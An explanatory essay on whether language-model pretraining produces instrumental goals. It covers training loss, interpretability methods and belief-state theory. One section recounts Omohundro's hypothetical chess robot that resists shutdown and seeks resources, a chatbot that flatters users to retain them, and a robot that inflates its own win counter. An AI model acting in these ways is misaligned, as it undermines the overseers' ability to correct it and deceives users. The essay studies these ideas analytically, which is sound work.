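# Whether pretraining objectives give rise to instrumental goals in language models

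## What a language model is trained to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, developers run the network over an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web, and adjust it until its probabilities fit that writing well. Prediction is the only task in this stage, yet the resulting models can answer questions, translate and do some arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether learning to predict text also gives models a representation of the world, plans, or even goals of their own.

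### Tokens and loss

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are usually single tokens, while words in other languages are split more often. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. In their running example, the phrase "So long and thanks for", a network might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities are conditional, meaning that they depend on the words so far. Once "all" is added to the phrase, the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77.

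The loss measures how badly the network predicted. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.6 on the right word costs 0.51 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), 0.9 costs 0.11, and 0.01 costs 4.6. For a whole text the costs add up:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

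Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar means "given". Multiplying all the conditional probabilities together gives the probability of the entire text, and logarithms turn products into sums, so $L$ is also the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the text as a whole. (In practice developers average over the tokens in a batch, which for a fixed amount of text changes only the scale.)

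Because the loss is logarithmic, it penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose that a certain phrase continues with "all" six times in ten and with "the" the other four. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 nats. One that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a lower loss whenever "all" turns up, but its average is 0.98. No predictor that sees only that phrase can average below 0.67, which it reaches by matching the real frequencies. The pretraining objective, the quantity that this stage minimises, therefore rewards accurate probabilities for what people write. It rewards truth and fairness only so far as the text reflects them. If most of the professors in the training text are "he", then, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a model may learn to assign a high probability to "he" after "The professor said that".

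### How the loss changes the network

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At the start of training, the weights hold no information about language, so the predictions are useless. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on the next batch of text.

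In the four-word example, the last step of the network gives the candidate words scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which a formula called the softmax turns into the probabilities above. If the real next word is "all", the loss is 0.82 nats. Gradient descent would then raise the score for "all" and lower the rest, with the largest cut for "the", the strongest wrong candidate. Moving the four scores by one full gradient step would take "all" from 0.44 to 0.64 and the loss from 0.82 to 0.45. Real training changes the scores only indirectly, by adjusting the network's weights in much smaller steps. The same weights serve every other text as well, so a change that helps with this phrase but hurts with a thousand others will not last. Nobody tells the network how to arrive at its probabilities, and training tends towards whatever weights lower the loss across the whole body of text.

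Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular input into a prediction. They change from one text to the next, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training is over. Most attempts to find out what a model represents involve reading or altering its activations.

In a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, each position in the text has its own list of activations, called the residual stream, that each layer updates in turn. Attention lets a position draw on the streams of earlier positions, but not later ones. In teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), for example, the activations for the word "it" draw heavily on those for "animal", the word that "it" refers to. Backpropagation follows these connections in reverse, so a bad prediction late in a passage can change how the network processes words near the beginning.

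During pretraining, a language model's predictions do not affect the text it sees next, which matters a good deal for any discussion of goals. Jurafsky and Martin introduce this feature with a guessing game that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. One player guesses a hidden passage word by word. After each wrong guess, the other player reveals the correct word, and the guesser continues from the true text so far. Pretraining works the same way, using a method called teacher forcing. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "the" after "thanks for", but the next word in the text is "all". Training penalizes the network for the mistake and still gives it "thanks for all" as the context for its next prediction.

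In pretraining, the network predicts text that somebody has already written, so its predictions have no effect on what follows. It cannot lower its later losses by steering the passage towards something easier to predict. An earlier position can pass only its activations to later ones. When people use a finished model, however, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the result back in, so the model's own output becomes part of what it has to continue.

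### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a 2023 talk with NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, that such a model in effect predicts how a random text from the internet continues, given its beginning (Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). This is enough for some useful behaviour. The web has many lists of questions with answers, so after the line "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" and then "Darwin" are likely tokens. But a base model may equally well continue with more questions, if pages that begin that way usually do.

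Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin describe two standard parts of it. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a judge, usually a person, accepted one and rejected the other. It makes responses like the accepted ones more probable, often through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

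The August 2026 release of the textbook lists a further part, reinforcement learning for reasoning. Sutskever explained the basic method in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model works on a problem for thousands of steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands. It gets a grade only once it has produced a solution, and that grade is the training signal for every step that led there. Unlike in teacher forcing, the model continues text it wrote itself, and a step counts as good if the whole attempt ended well, however improbable that step would have been on the web.

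According to the lecture notes *RLHF and Alignment*, every modern conversational system, from ChatGPT to Claude to Gemini, uses post-training based on reinforcement learning. Its scale relative to pretraining is harder to establish. Sutskever told Patel that companies were by then using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he cited talk on Twitter as his source, so the claim is hearsay, though he is well placed to judge it.

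It is hard to learn about pretraining from the best-known achievements of current models, because a model that proves a theorem or writes a large working program in 2026 has been trained both on prediction and through long practice on graded problems. It seems unsafe to credit these achievements to pretraining alone on the basis of Sutskever's claim, in the talk with Huang, that post-training teaches no new knowledge and only conveys to the network how its developers want it to behave. He was speaking the day after GPT-4's release about training for helpfulness and good conduct, and models have since spent a great deal of training on working out solutions.

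Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make a philosophical case for the same caution in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to refine it for play. On their account, a network that developers later optimise to give advice or answer questions is no longer only a predictor, even though it still produces one token at a time. Clearer evidence about pretraining has to come from base models, small networks trained only on prediction, or comparisons of the same model before and after post-training.

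### The dispute over what prediction teaches

In an earlier interview, in March 2023, Patel suggested to Sutskever that a system trained to predict people might match them but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, with a remark that now represents one side of the debate: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. He granted that prediction is a matter of statistics. But people with thoughts and feelings wrote the text, and he thought a network could capture its statistics really well only by capturing whatever about people and the world produces them.

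His best-known illustration comes from the talk with Huang. On the last page of a detective novel, the detective has gathered everyone in a room, and the next word is the culprit's name. A reader who has followed the clues can predict that word better than one who has not. The example shows that understanding would lower the loss, but not that gradient descent will produce it. Simpler cues also lower the loss, such as how often each name has come up or which kind of character is usually guilty in such novels. The name is only one of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens in the novel, so it contributes little to the total loss.

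Two years earlier, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and without reference to meaning, and called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Their main argument is that a language pairs forms with meanings but the training data contain only the forms, so the model has no access to the meanings. They attributed the apparent coherence of its output to human readers, who automatically imagine a writer with something to convey. They also cited work in which careful changes to the test data removed cues that language models had been exploiting on tests of understanding. Those results concerned systems such as BERT, a 2018 model, and bear only weakly on later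 ones. The argument about form is more general and does not depend on a model's size or capability.

Sutskever's colour example, also from the talk with Huang, works as a reply to it. He said that networks that have never been given an image can still tell that red is closer to orange than to blue, because facts about how things look slowly leak into how people write. He offered no measurements. Someone on the other side could answer that knowing which colour words appear together is just more knowledge of form. It is not obvious what a model would have to do in conversation to settle the matter.

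One problem is that Sutskever and Bender's group both infer what must be inside the network from how it is trained, he from the objective and they from the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, treat the two positions as competing intuitions about what transformers represent, and call Sutskever's kind of intuition natural but not formal. Examining the network's activations is a more direct way to find out what it represents.

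The charge that language models are parrots differs from the common phrase "just a next-token predictor". Grzankowski and colleagues observe that the phrase describes what a system does, while the charge concerns whether meaning plays any part in how the system does it, and that a mechanism for predicting words could in principle use meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) also argues that the process that shaped a system need not resemble the thinking inside it. For example, evolution shaped people to reproduce, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction.

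In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and her co-authors wrote that text from a language model has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's mind behind it. A model could have one of these without the others. For example, a network might accurately track a chess game it is reading about without wanting anything. The claim that pretraining gives rise to instrumental goals can likewise mean that training builds abilities because they lower the loss, that the model does work at one word that helps it predict a later one, or that the model itself tries to bring about certain outcomes. Which of these does next-token prediction produce, and how much of the apparent purpose in the models of 2026 comes from later training?

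## What could count as an instrumental goal

A person wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps bring about something else. For someone saving up for a house, the money is an instrumental goal because it will buy the house. The house is the final goal in this simplified example, though most people want a house for the sake of something further, such as comfort or security. People who say that pretraining gives language models instrumental goals are borrowing this vocabulary, and often a well-known argument about advanced AI as well.

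### Convergent instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid damage and acquire resources.

Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that a robot that values only winning at chess will try to stop people from turning it off, because it cannot win games once it is off. It will do so even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he argued that the robot would also develop a subgoal of getting money, because money would buy chess books and tutors.

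In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some instrumental goals raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He attached conditions to them. For example, the case for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own.

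Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but that filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies. An agent can have an instrumental goal without any feeling about it, as long as it acts because the action serves its ends.

Both arguments start from a system that already has a goal. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and added that he did not care whether people build it from neural nets or theorem provers. A language model is a neural net, but people disagree about whether it meets this definition. The convergence argument therefore can't show that pretraining produces goals, only what would probably follow if it did.

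An agent will not seek everything that would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the convergence thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks defenders of the thesis often argue for Goal Realization and then assume Goal Pursuit.

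### Capabilities, preparation and goals

In discussions of language models, the phrase "instrumental goal" covers three claims that are further apart than Thorstad's two.

A loss-lowering capability is an ability that training builds because it improves prediction. After "the keys to the cabinet", the next word is more likely to be "are" than "is", because the subject is "keys". A network that tracks the subject will predict such verbs better than one that uses only the nearest noun, so gradient descent will tend to strengthen whatever does the tracking. The ability is instrumental to a low loss, as a sharp edge is instrumental to cutting, but this doesn't show that the network has a goal.

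Preparatory computation is work that a network does at one position in a text because the result is useful at a later one. For example, the rhyme at the end of a line of verse has little bearing on the next word but strongly affects a word eight or ten places later. A network could work out the rhyming sound early and store it in its activations for use at later positions. This sounds more like planning, but the network might still have no preference about how the poem turns out.

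A goal of the model is an outcome that the model represents and selects its outputs to bring about. The goal is instrumental if the model seeks that outcome for the sake of another. For example, a chatbot would have an instrumental goal of pleasing its user if it represented the user coming back tomorrow and chose flattering words to make that happen. The convergence argument applies only to goals of this kind, so it gives no reason to expect a network to resist being switched off just because it has a mechanism for tracking grammatical subjects.

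Knowledge of the world lowers the loss, and training minimises the loss, but these facts describe the training process and do not establish that the model seeks knowledge as a means of predicting well. Pretraining uses the loss only to adjust the weights, and the network does not receive it as an input. To seek knowledge for this purpose, the model would have to represent accurate prediction as an outcome and choose its outputs to achieve it. Some models may do this, but that claim would need separate evidence.

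Even when a trained system has a goal, knowing what training optimised may not be enough to identify it. Omohundro imagined that the chess robot counts its wins in an internal register. A robot whose goal is to maximise this number can increase it directly and stop playing chess, but doing so would not help a robot whose goal is to win games. The two robots might still behave identically during training if winning was the only way to raise the number.

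### A heart, a thermostat, a squirrel and a saver

These distinctions are easy to state for clear cases, so it is worth trying them on some awkward ones.

Hearts exist because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. Pumping is instrumental to survival in the same sense that tracking a sentence's subject is instrumental to a language model's predictions. But pumping is a function of the heart rather than a goal, because a heart does not represent survival and cannot switch to another method when pumping fails.

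A thermostat comes closer. Its dial position represents a temperature, and it turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than that. It barely meets the definition above, although some people would call that temperature its goal. It doesn't really select anything, because one comparison triggers one fixed response. If the radiator were moved into the next room, the thermostat would heat that room all day. It has no instrumental goal, since nothing inside it connects burning fuel with getting warm.

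Suppose a squirrel buries nuts in autumn with no idea that winter is coming. Natural selection favoured this behaviour because it provides food months later. The squirrel may well have a goal, such as getting this nut under the soil, and it may try a second spot if the ground is too hard in the first. But surviving the winter is not one of its goals, though it is easy to mistake for one because it explains why squirrels bury nuts. The nearest equivalent to this behaviour in a language model is preparatory computation.

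A person who saves for retirement foresees being old and short of income, and chooses saving from several ways of dealing with it. If she learns that inflation will wipe out her savings, she may buy property instead. If she learns that she has a year to live, she will probably stop saving. A squirrel would go on burying nuts even if winter no longer came. This suggests a test for instrumental goals, in which researchers break the connection between the means and the end, let the system find out, and see whether it gives up the means. The test is imperfect, since people also save out of habit, or because an employer enrolled them in a pension plan. It is still a stricter standard than an argument from incentives. Incentive diagrams show what a training set-up would reward a system for influencing, but the system may never learn to seek it.

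### Whether a goal has to be represented

The definition used here requires the model to represent the outcome, a requirement some philosophers would reject. The best-known alternative is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program does this without thinking when they assume that the program wants to protect its queen. In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if people can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail this way, and no further fact about its internal workings determines whether it has them.

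Defining goals by behaviour has an obvious attraction for anyone who studies language models. The main objection is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Ned Block illustrated this in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Chess endgame tablebases are a real counterpart. They list the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. A human opponent does best to treat a tablebase as a player that wants to win, but using it only involves looking up an entry. Software searched for the winning moves earlier, by working backwards from checkmate, and the tablebase has no entries for positions with eight pieces.

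Dennett could reply that no table of feasible size would cope with open-ended situations, so anything that does cope deserves the description. That seems right as far as it goes, but language models are still a difficult case because the optimisation that explains their purposeful-looking output may have happened in advance, during training, much as the tablebase's did before play. It is also unclear whose goals the stance picks out. A base model that continues a story about an ambitious politician will produce scheming dialogue. The best way to predict that dialogue is to ask what the politician wants, but we may learn nothing from this about what the model wants.

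The rival view is that a system has a goal only if some internal state represents the outcome and steers the system's behavior. Bostrom leans this way when he says that an agent's motivations may have to be functionally integrated with its decision processes for the agent to "have" them. The best objection comes from Dennett, who described a chess program whose designer remarked that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful and accurately described how the program played, but nothing in the program represented such a rule. The tendency resulted from many other parts working together. Omohundro likewise allowed that the goals of early systems might be implicit in an algorithm.

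Requiring representation is still the better way to judge claims about instrumental goals. The convergence argument applies only to systems that can find new means to their ends when the old ones fail, and a represented outcome that guides the choice of outputs would explain how they could do so. But the objection shows that failing to find such a representation is weak evidence that no goal exists, because a goal may be spread across the network in a form that nobody has thought to look for.

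### Functions and by-products

Claims about loss-lowering capabilities also need care, because a thing's usefulness doesn't by itself explain why it exists. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. The thumping noise a heart makes is useful to doctors, but hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function.

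Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) summarizes a theory she published in 1984. Roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and exists because they performed it. A diseased heart that cannot pump therefore still has pumping as its function. Millikan also accepted the odd consequence that, if molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you, the double's heart would pump blood without having pumping as its function, because it would have the wrong history.

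A selected effect of a trait is an effect that explains why selection or training built and kept the trait. *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains that the main alternative to defining functions as selected effects is to count any causal role a part plays within a larger system as a function. Millikan points out that clouds have such a role in the water cycle, because they produce rain, but have no purpose. A product's use can also differ from the purpose it was designed for. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but according to Grzankowski and colleagues, its makers developed it to displace water and seem never to have refined it for lubrication. Neither watching WD-40 work on a hinge nor analyzing its chemistry would reveal this history.

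Millikan's theory does not automatically carry over to neural networks, since gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than copying successful parts from one generation to the next. But under the second clause of her definition, an item can also get its function from the device that produced it, if that device normally does its own job by producing such items. Engineers use gradient descent to lower the loss, and it does this by building mechanisms in the network. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that derived functions of this sort cover traits that selection produces within a single lifetime. If so, they should also cover what training produces.

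Other features of a trained network may be by-products. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's famous 1979 example of a by-product was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. Setting a dome on rounded arches inevitably creates these spaces, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin were criticising biologists who assumed that every trait is an adaptation and then made up a story about its use. Someone who explains every structure in a language model by its contribution to prediction could make the same mistake.

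### Testing for presence, use and selection

To show that a capability is instrumental to prediction, researchers have to establish that the network has it, uses it to predict, and developed it during training because it lowered the loss. Each claim requires a different kind of experiment.

Researchers usually test for presence with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from the network's activations. If a probe can tell from the activations at "cabinet" whether the subject was singular or plural, the activations contain that information in some form. But the probe may have learned the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network cannot have learned labels that were invented after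 its training, so success on the control task measures how much the probe can memorise. A convincing probe does much better on the real task than on the control.

Even when a probe convincingly reads information from a network's activations, the network may not use that information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this with rhyming couplets. Their probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three large models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the Gemma model, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the other two almost none did, because those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In those two models, attention to that word may have put information about the rhyme into the activations at the line break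 without any later computation using it.

Ma and Rui's replacement of activations is an intervention, a change made inside the network to see whether the output changes as researchers predicted. Researchers have also used interventions this way on networks that play the board game Othello. Interventions are the best available evidence of use, but they can produce both false positives and false negatives. Setting activations to zero may put the network into a state it never enters on real text, so that predictions get worse for reasons unrelated to the capability. Swapping in activations from another real text reduces that risk. A null result can also mislead. When Ma and Rui changed attention heads (the units that carry information between positions) one at a time in the Gemma model, no single head had a measurable effect, but changing five together moved 46% of the completions to the other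 rhyme.

Neither method shows why the mechanism exists, which requires evidence about training. In an ideal experiment, researchers would train two networks that differ only in whether the capability could lower the loss, and check which of them develops it. For preparatory computation, they could approximate this with myopic training, which stops errors at later positions from shaping the computation at earlier ones. But training a large model twice is expensive, and changing the data usually introduces other differences too. A cheaper option is to examine checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, and see whether the mechanism appears when the corresponding part of the loss falls. A close match in timing would be suggestive but not conclusive, because many abilities improve at once during training.

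### How Claude predicts a line break

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, shows how far these methods can get on a modest capability of Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicting line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of fixed width, so a model that reads them has to predict where each line will end. This is difficult because the model receives tokens and is not directly given their length in characters or the width of the page. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks well by the third line.

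In the main example, the text wraps at about 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the line so far, mostly from the number of tokens since the last break and the average token length, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. Each of these heads responds most strongly when a particular number of characters remains, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space left. Near the end of the network, the model combines that estimate with the length of the likely next word and predicts a break if the word will not fit.

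A linear probe after the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, which is very good evidence that the count is present. But the probe was misleading about the count's form. A linear probe is designed to find a quantity that increases along a straight line, whereas the model represents the count as a position on a twisting curve that lies mostly within six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They found the right quantities only after an automatic method broke the activations down into simpler features.

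They also showed that the model uses the count. Compared with erasing random dimensions, erasing the dimensions that carry the count made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, they replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line. That result would be hard to explain if the count existed only in the probe.

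The case for selection is good but indirect. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Michaud and colleagues rather than comparing training runs themselves. That work grouped tokens by how training on each one would change the model's weights. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights, predicting line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the 400 largest groups. So errors on these tokens push the weights in a common direction, at least in that model, as one would expect if training builds a mechanism for the task.

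T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a reproduction on open models, reports that GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7% of the breaks in text wrapped at 150 characters, while Pythia-410m, a smaller model, predicted 63.8%. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data, which is plausible because Pythia's training text includes code, emails and court opinions, while GPT-2's came from web pages. But the two families differ in other ways too, so the comparison is not the controlled experiment needed to show selection. The results also show again that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to a model's behavior. Character position was slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m (an R² of 0.744 against 0.724), yet Pythia-160m predicted only 36.1% of the breaks.

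Some features of the mechanism are probably by-products. Because the model packs 150 counts into about six dimensions, activations for counts that are far apart come out slightly similar, though later steps largely cancel out this interference. The mechanism can also fail when the string "@@" appears in prose. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where it makes sense to restart the count, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum text, it drew those heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Training presumably kept this behavior because it helps with code, and the failure in ordinary prose is a side effect.

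Claude 3.5 Haiku has been through post-training, so the study alone cannot show that the mechanism came from pretraining. However, the Pythia models also learned to predict line breaks, and they are base models. Together, these results make line counting one of the clearest examples of a loss-lowering capability. Part of it may also be preparatory computation. The model records the width of each line at the line break, where later positions look it up, although only evidence from training could show that the model records the width because later positions need it. The study gives no evidence of a goal. A model trying to produce even lines might choose a shorter word to fill the last eight characters, whereas the mechanism in Claude takes the expected word as given and computes whether it fits.

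## The argument that prediction requires modelling what produced the text

Sutskever offered his claim about prediction and "the underlying reality" as an intuition, but much of it has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of optimal prediction. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

- A predictor reaches the lowest possible loss only if it gives every token its true conditional probability.
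- Those probabilities depend on the hidden state of whatever is producing the text.
- An ideal predictor therefore has to tell apart any two pasts that lead to different futures.
- Training brings real networks close enough to the ideal for the same to be roughly true of them.
- A network that keeps these distinctions has a world model.

The steps about ideal predictors are hard to dispute when stated carefully. The argument is more likely to fail when those steps are applied to real networks, or when the result is described as a world model. Even if every step holds, the argument only establishes that a model has a capability that lowers its loss, not that it has a goal.

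### What the lowest loss requires

Suppose that text follows the probabilities $P$ and a network predicts with the probabilities $Q$. Its average loss is

$$H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the text, the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid. $D(P \,\|\, Q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$. In the earlier example with "all" and "the", the entropy was 0.67 nats and the overconfident network's divergence was 0.31 nats.

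This formula applies to text the network was not trained on. On a fixed training set, a network could score better than the true probabilities by memorising what comes next. But Llama 3.1 405B was trained on at least 37 tokens per weight, which leaves little room for storing the text word for word.

The claim that these probabilities depend on a hidden state is usually stated using a hidden Markov model, an imaginary machine with a set of internal states. At each step the machine emits a token and moves to a state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Shai and colleagues point out that such a machine can represent the source of any set of token sequences if it can have infinitely many states. For text made of matching brackets, for example, the states could form an endless chain, with one for each depth of nesting.

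This generality makes the premise easier to defend but weaker than it sounds. A "hidden state" is whatever summary of the past bears on the future of the text, and it need not be a murderer or a room full of suspects. Infinitely many different machines can produce the same text, so the theory uses a minimal one. An ideal predictor therefore has to track something that has the same effects on the text as whatever wrote it, but that could be much simpler than the writer.

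### Pasts with different futures

A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states after seeing the output so far. If the observer's belief is the row vector $\eta$ and the next token is $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

This formula applies Bayes' rule one token at a time. Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the machine, starting in one state, emits $x$ and moves to another. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. This sum is the probability that the observer gave to $x$ beforehand, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

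Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that outputs a 0, a 1 and then a random bit, over and over. It has three hidden states, one for each position in this cycle. An observer who starts without knowing where the process is in the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is 0. If a 0 was due (probability 1/3), a 1 is due next. If the random bit was due (also 1/3), it had an even chance of being 0, so this case contributes 1/6 to "0 due". A 1 can't have been due. Dividing by the total probability of seeing a 0, which is 1/2, gives 2/3 for "1 due" and 1/3 for "0 due". If the second token is 1, only "1 due" could have produced it, so the random bit must come next. If the first two tokens are "10" instead, the same steps give the observer equal probabilities for "0 due" and "1 due".

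| History | 0 due | 1 due | Random bit due | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three histories give even odds for the next token, so a predictor that only had to predict that token could treat them alike, but it would do worse on the token after. If the next token is 0, "010" must continue with 0 and "100" must continue with 1. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" alike could do no better than even odds here, a loss of 0.69 nats on a token that it could have predicted with certainty.

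Training on the next token alone can still reward information about the distant future, because every later token is eventually the next token. A recurrent network carries everything it retains from one position to the next in a single state, and Shai and colleagues cite a proof that the best possible predictor of this kind must hold all of this information in that state. They acknowledge that transformers are less clear-cut. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens and recompute the information when it needs it, so the theory doesn't settle where or when the network has to store it.

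### What it costs to lose a distinction

A network that falls short of the ideal will miss some distinctions between states of the world, and how well it predicts depends on which ones. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves how much missing a distinction increases prediction loss. Suppose a model's internal code sorts the possible states of the world into groups, and the model can predict using only the group and the preceding text. Its best policy is to average the predictions that suit each state in the group, weighted by how common the states are. Its loss then exceeds the minimum by exactly the Jensen–Shannon divergence of those predictions, which is their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the group average.

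Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. In the other, each has probability 0.5. A model that merges the states should predict "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. The entropy of that prediction is 0.61 nats, while the entropies of the two separate predictions are 0.33 and 0.69 nats, an average of 0.51. Merging the states therefore raises the expected loss by about 0.10 nats per token.

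The loss rises by that much only in contexts where the two states make this difference. If only one context in a thousand is like this, the average increase is 0.0001 nats. In Sutskever's detective novel example, with five equally plausible suspects, knowing the culprit reduces the loss on the name by 1.6 nats, but averaged over a hundred thousand tokens this is 0.000016 nats per token. (Keeping track of who did what also helps predict many other sentences, so the real incentive is larger.) Dalla Riva's small experiments use languages as the "world states", with translations of texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. This is an easy case, since the language of a text affects almost every word.

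The simplest code with the minimum loss keeps every distinction that affects the training text and drops the others, since dropping them does not raise the loss. So a model could predict its training data perfectly and still fail when users ask about something that depends on a dropped distinction. As Dalla Riva stresses, the theorem describes the optimum and does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach it.

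Dalla Riva also suggests that some important distinctions, such as whether a proof is valid or a program correct, have only a weak effect on which token comes next. A subtly wrong proof mostly uses the same words as a right one. If so, pretraining does little to teach a model to tell them apart, and developers may have to do that later, by rewarding correct solutions or by building on the models that do well on tests. That would fit the long training on graded problems that current models get, but the theorem does not establish how weak the effect is in a real training corpus, which would have to be measured.

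### Belief states in small networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether training produces belief states by using training data from a process they invented, so they knew the correct belief for every input. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

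They trained a small transformer to predict the tokens without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression from its final activations, 64 numbers at each position, to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the projected activations. As a control, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the overall shape of the target but broke its link with the text. The regression then mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell.

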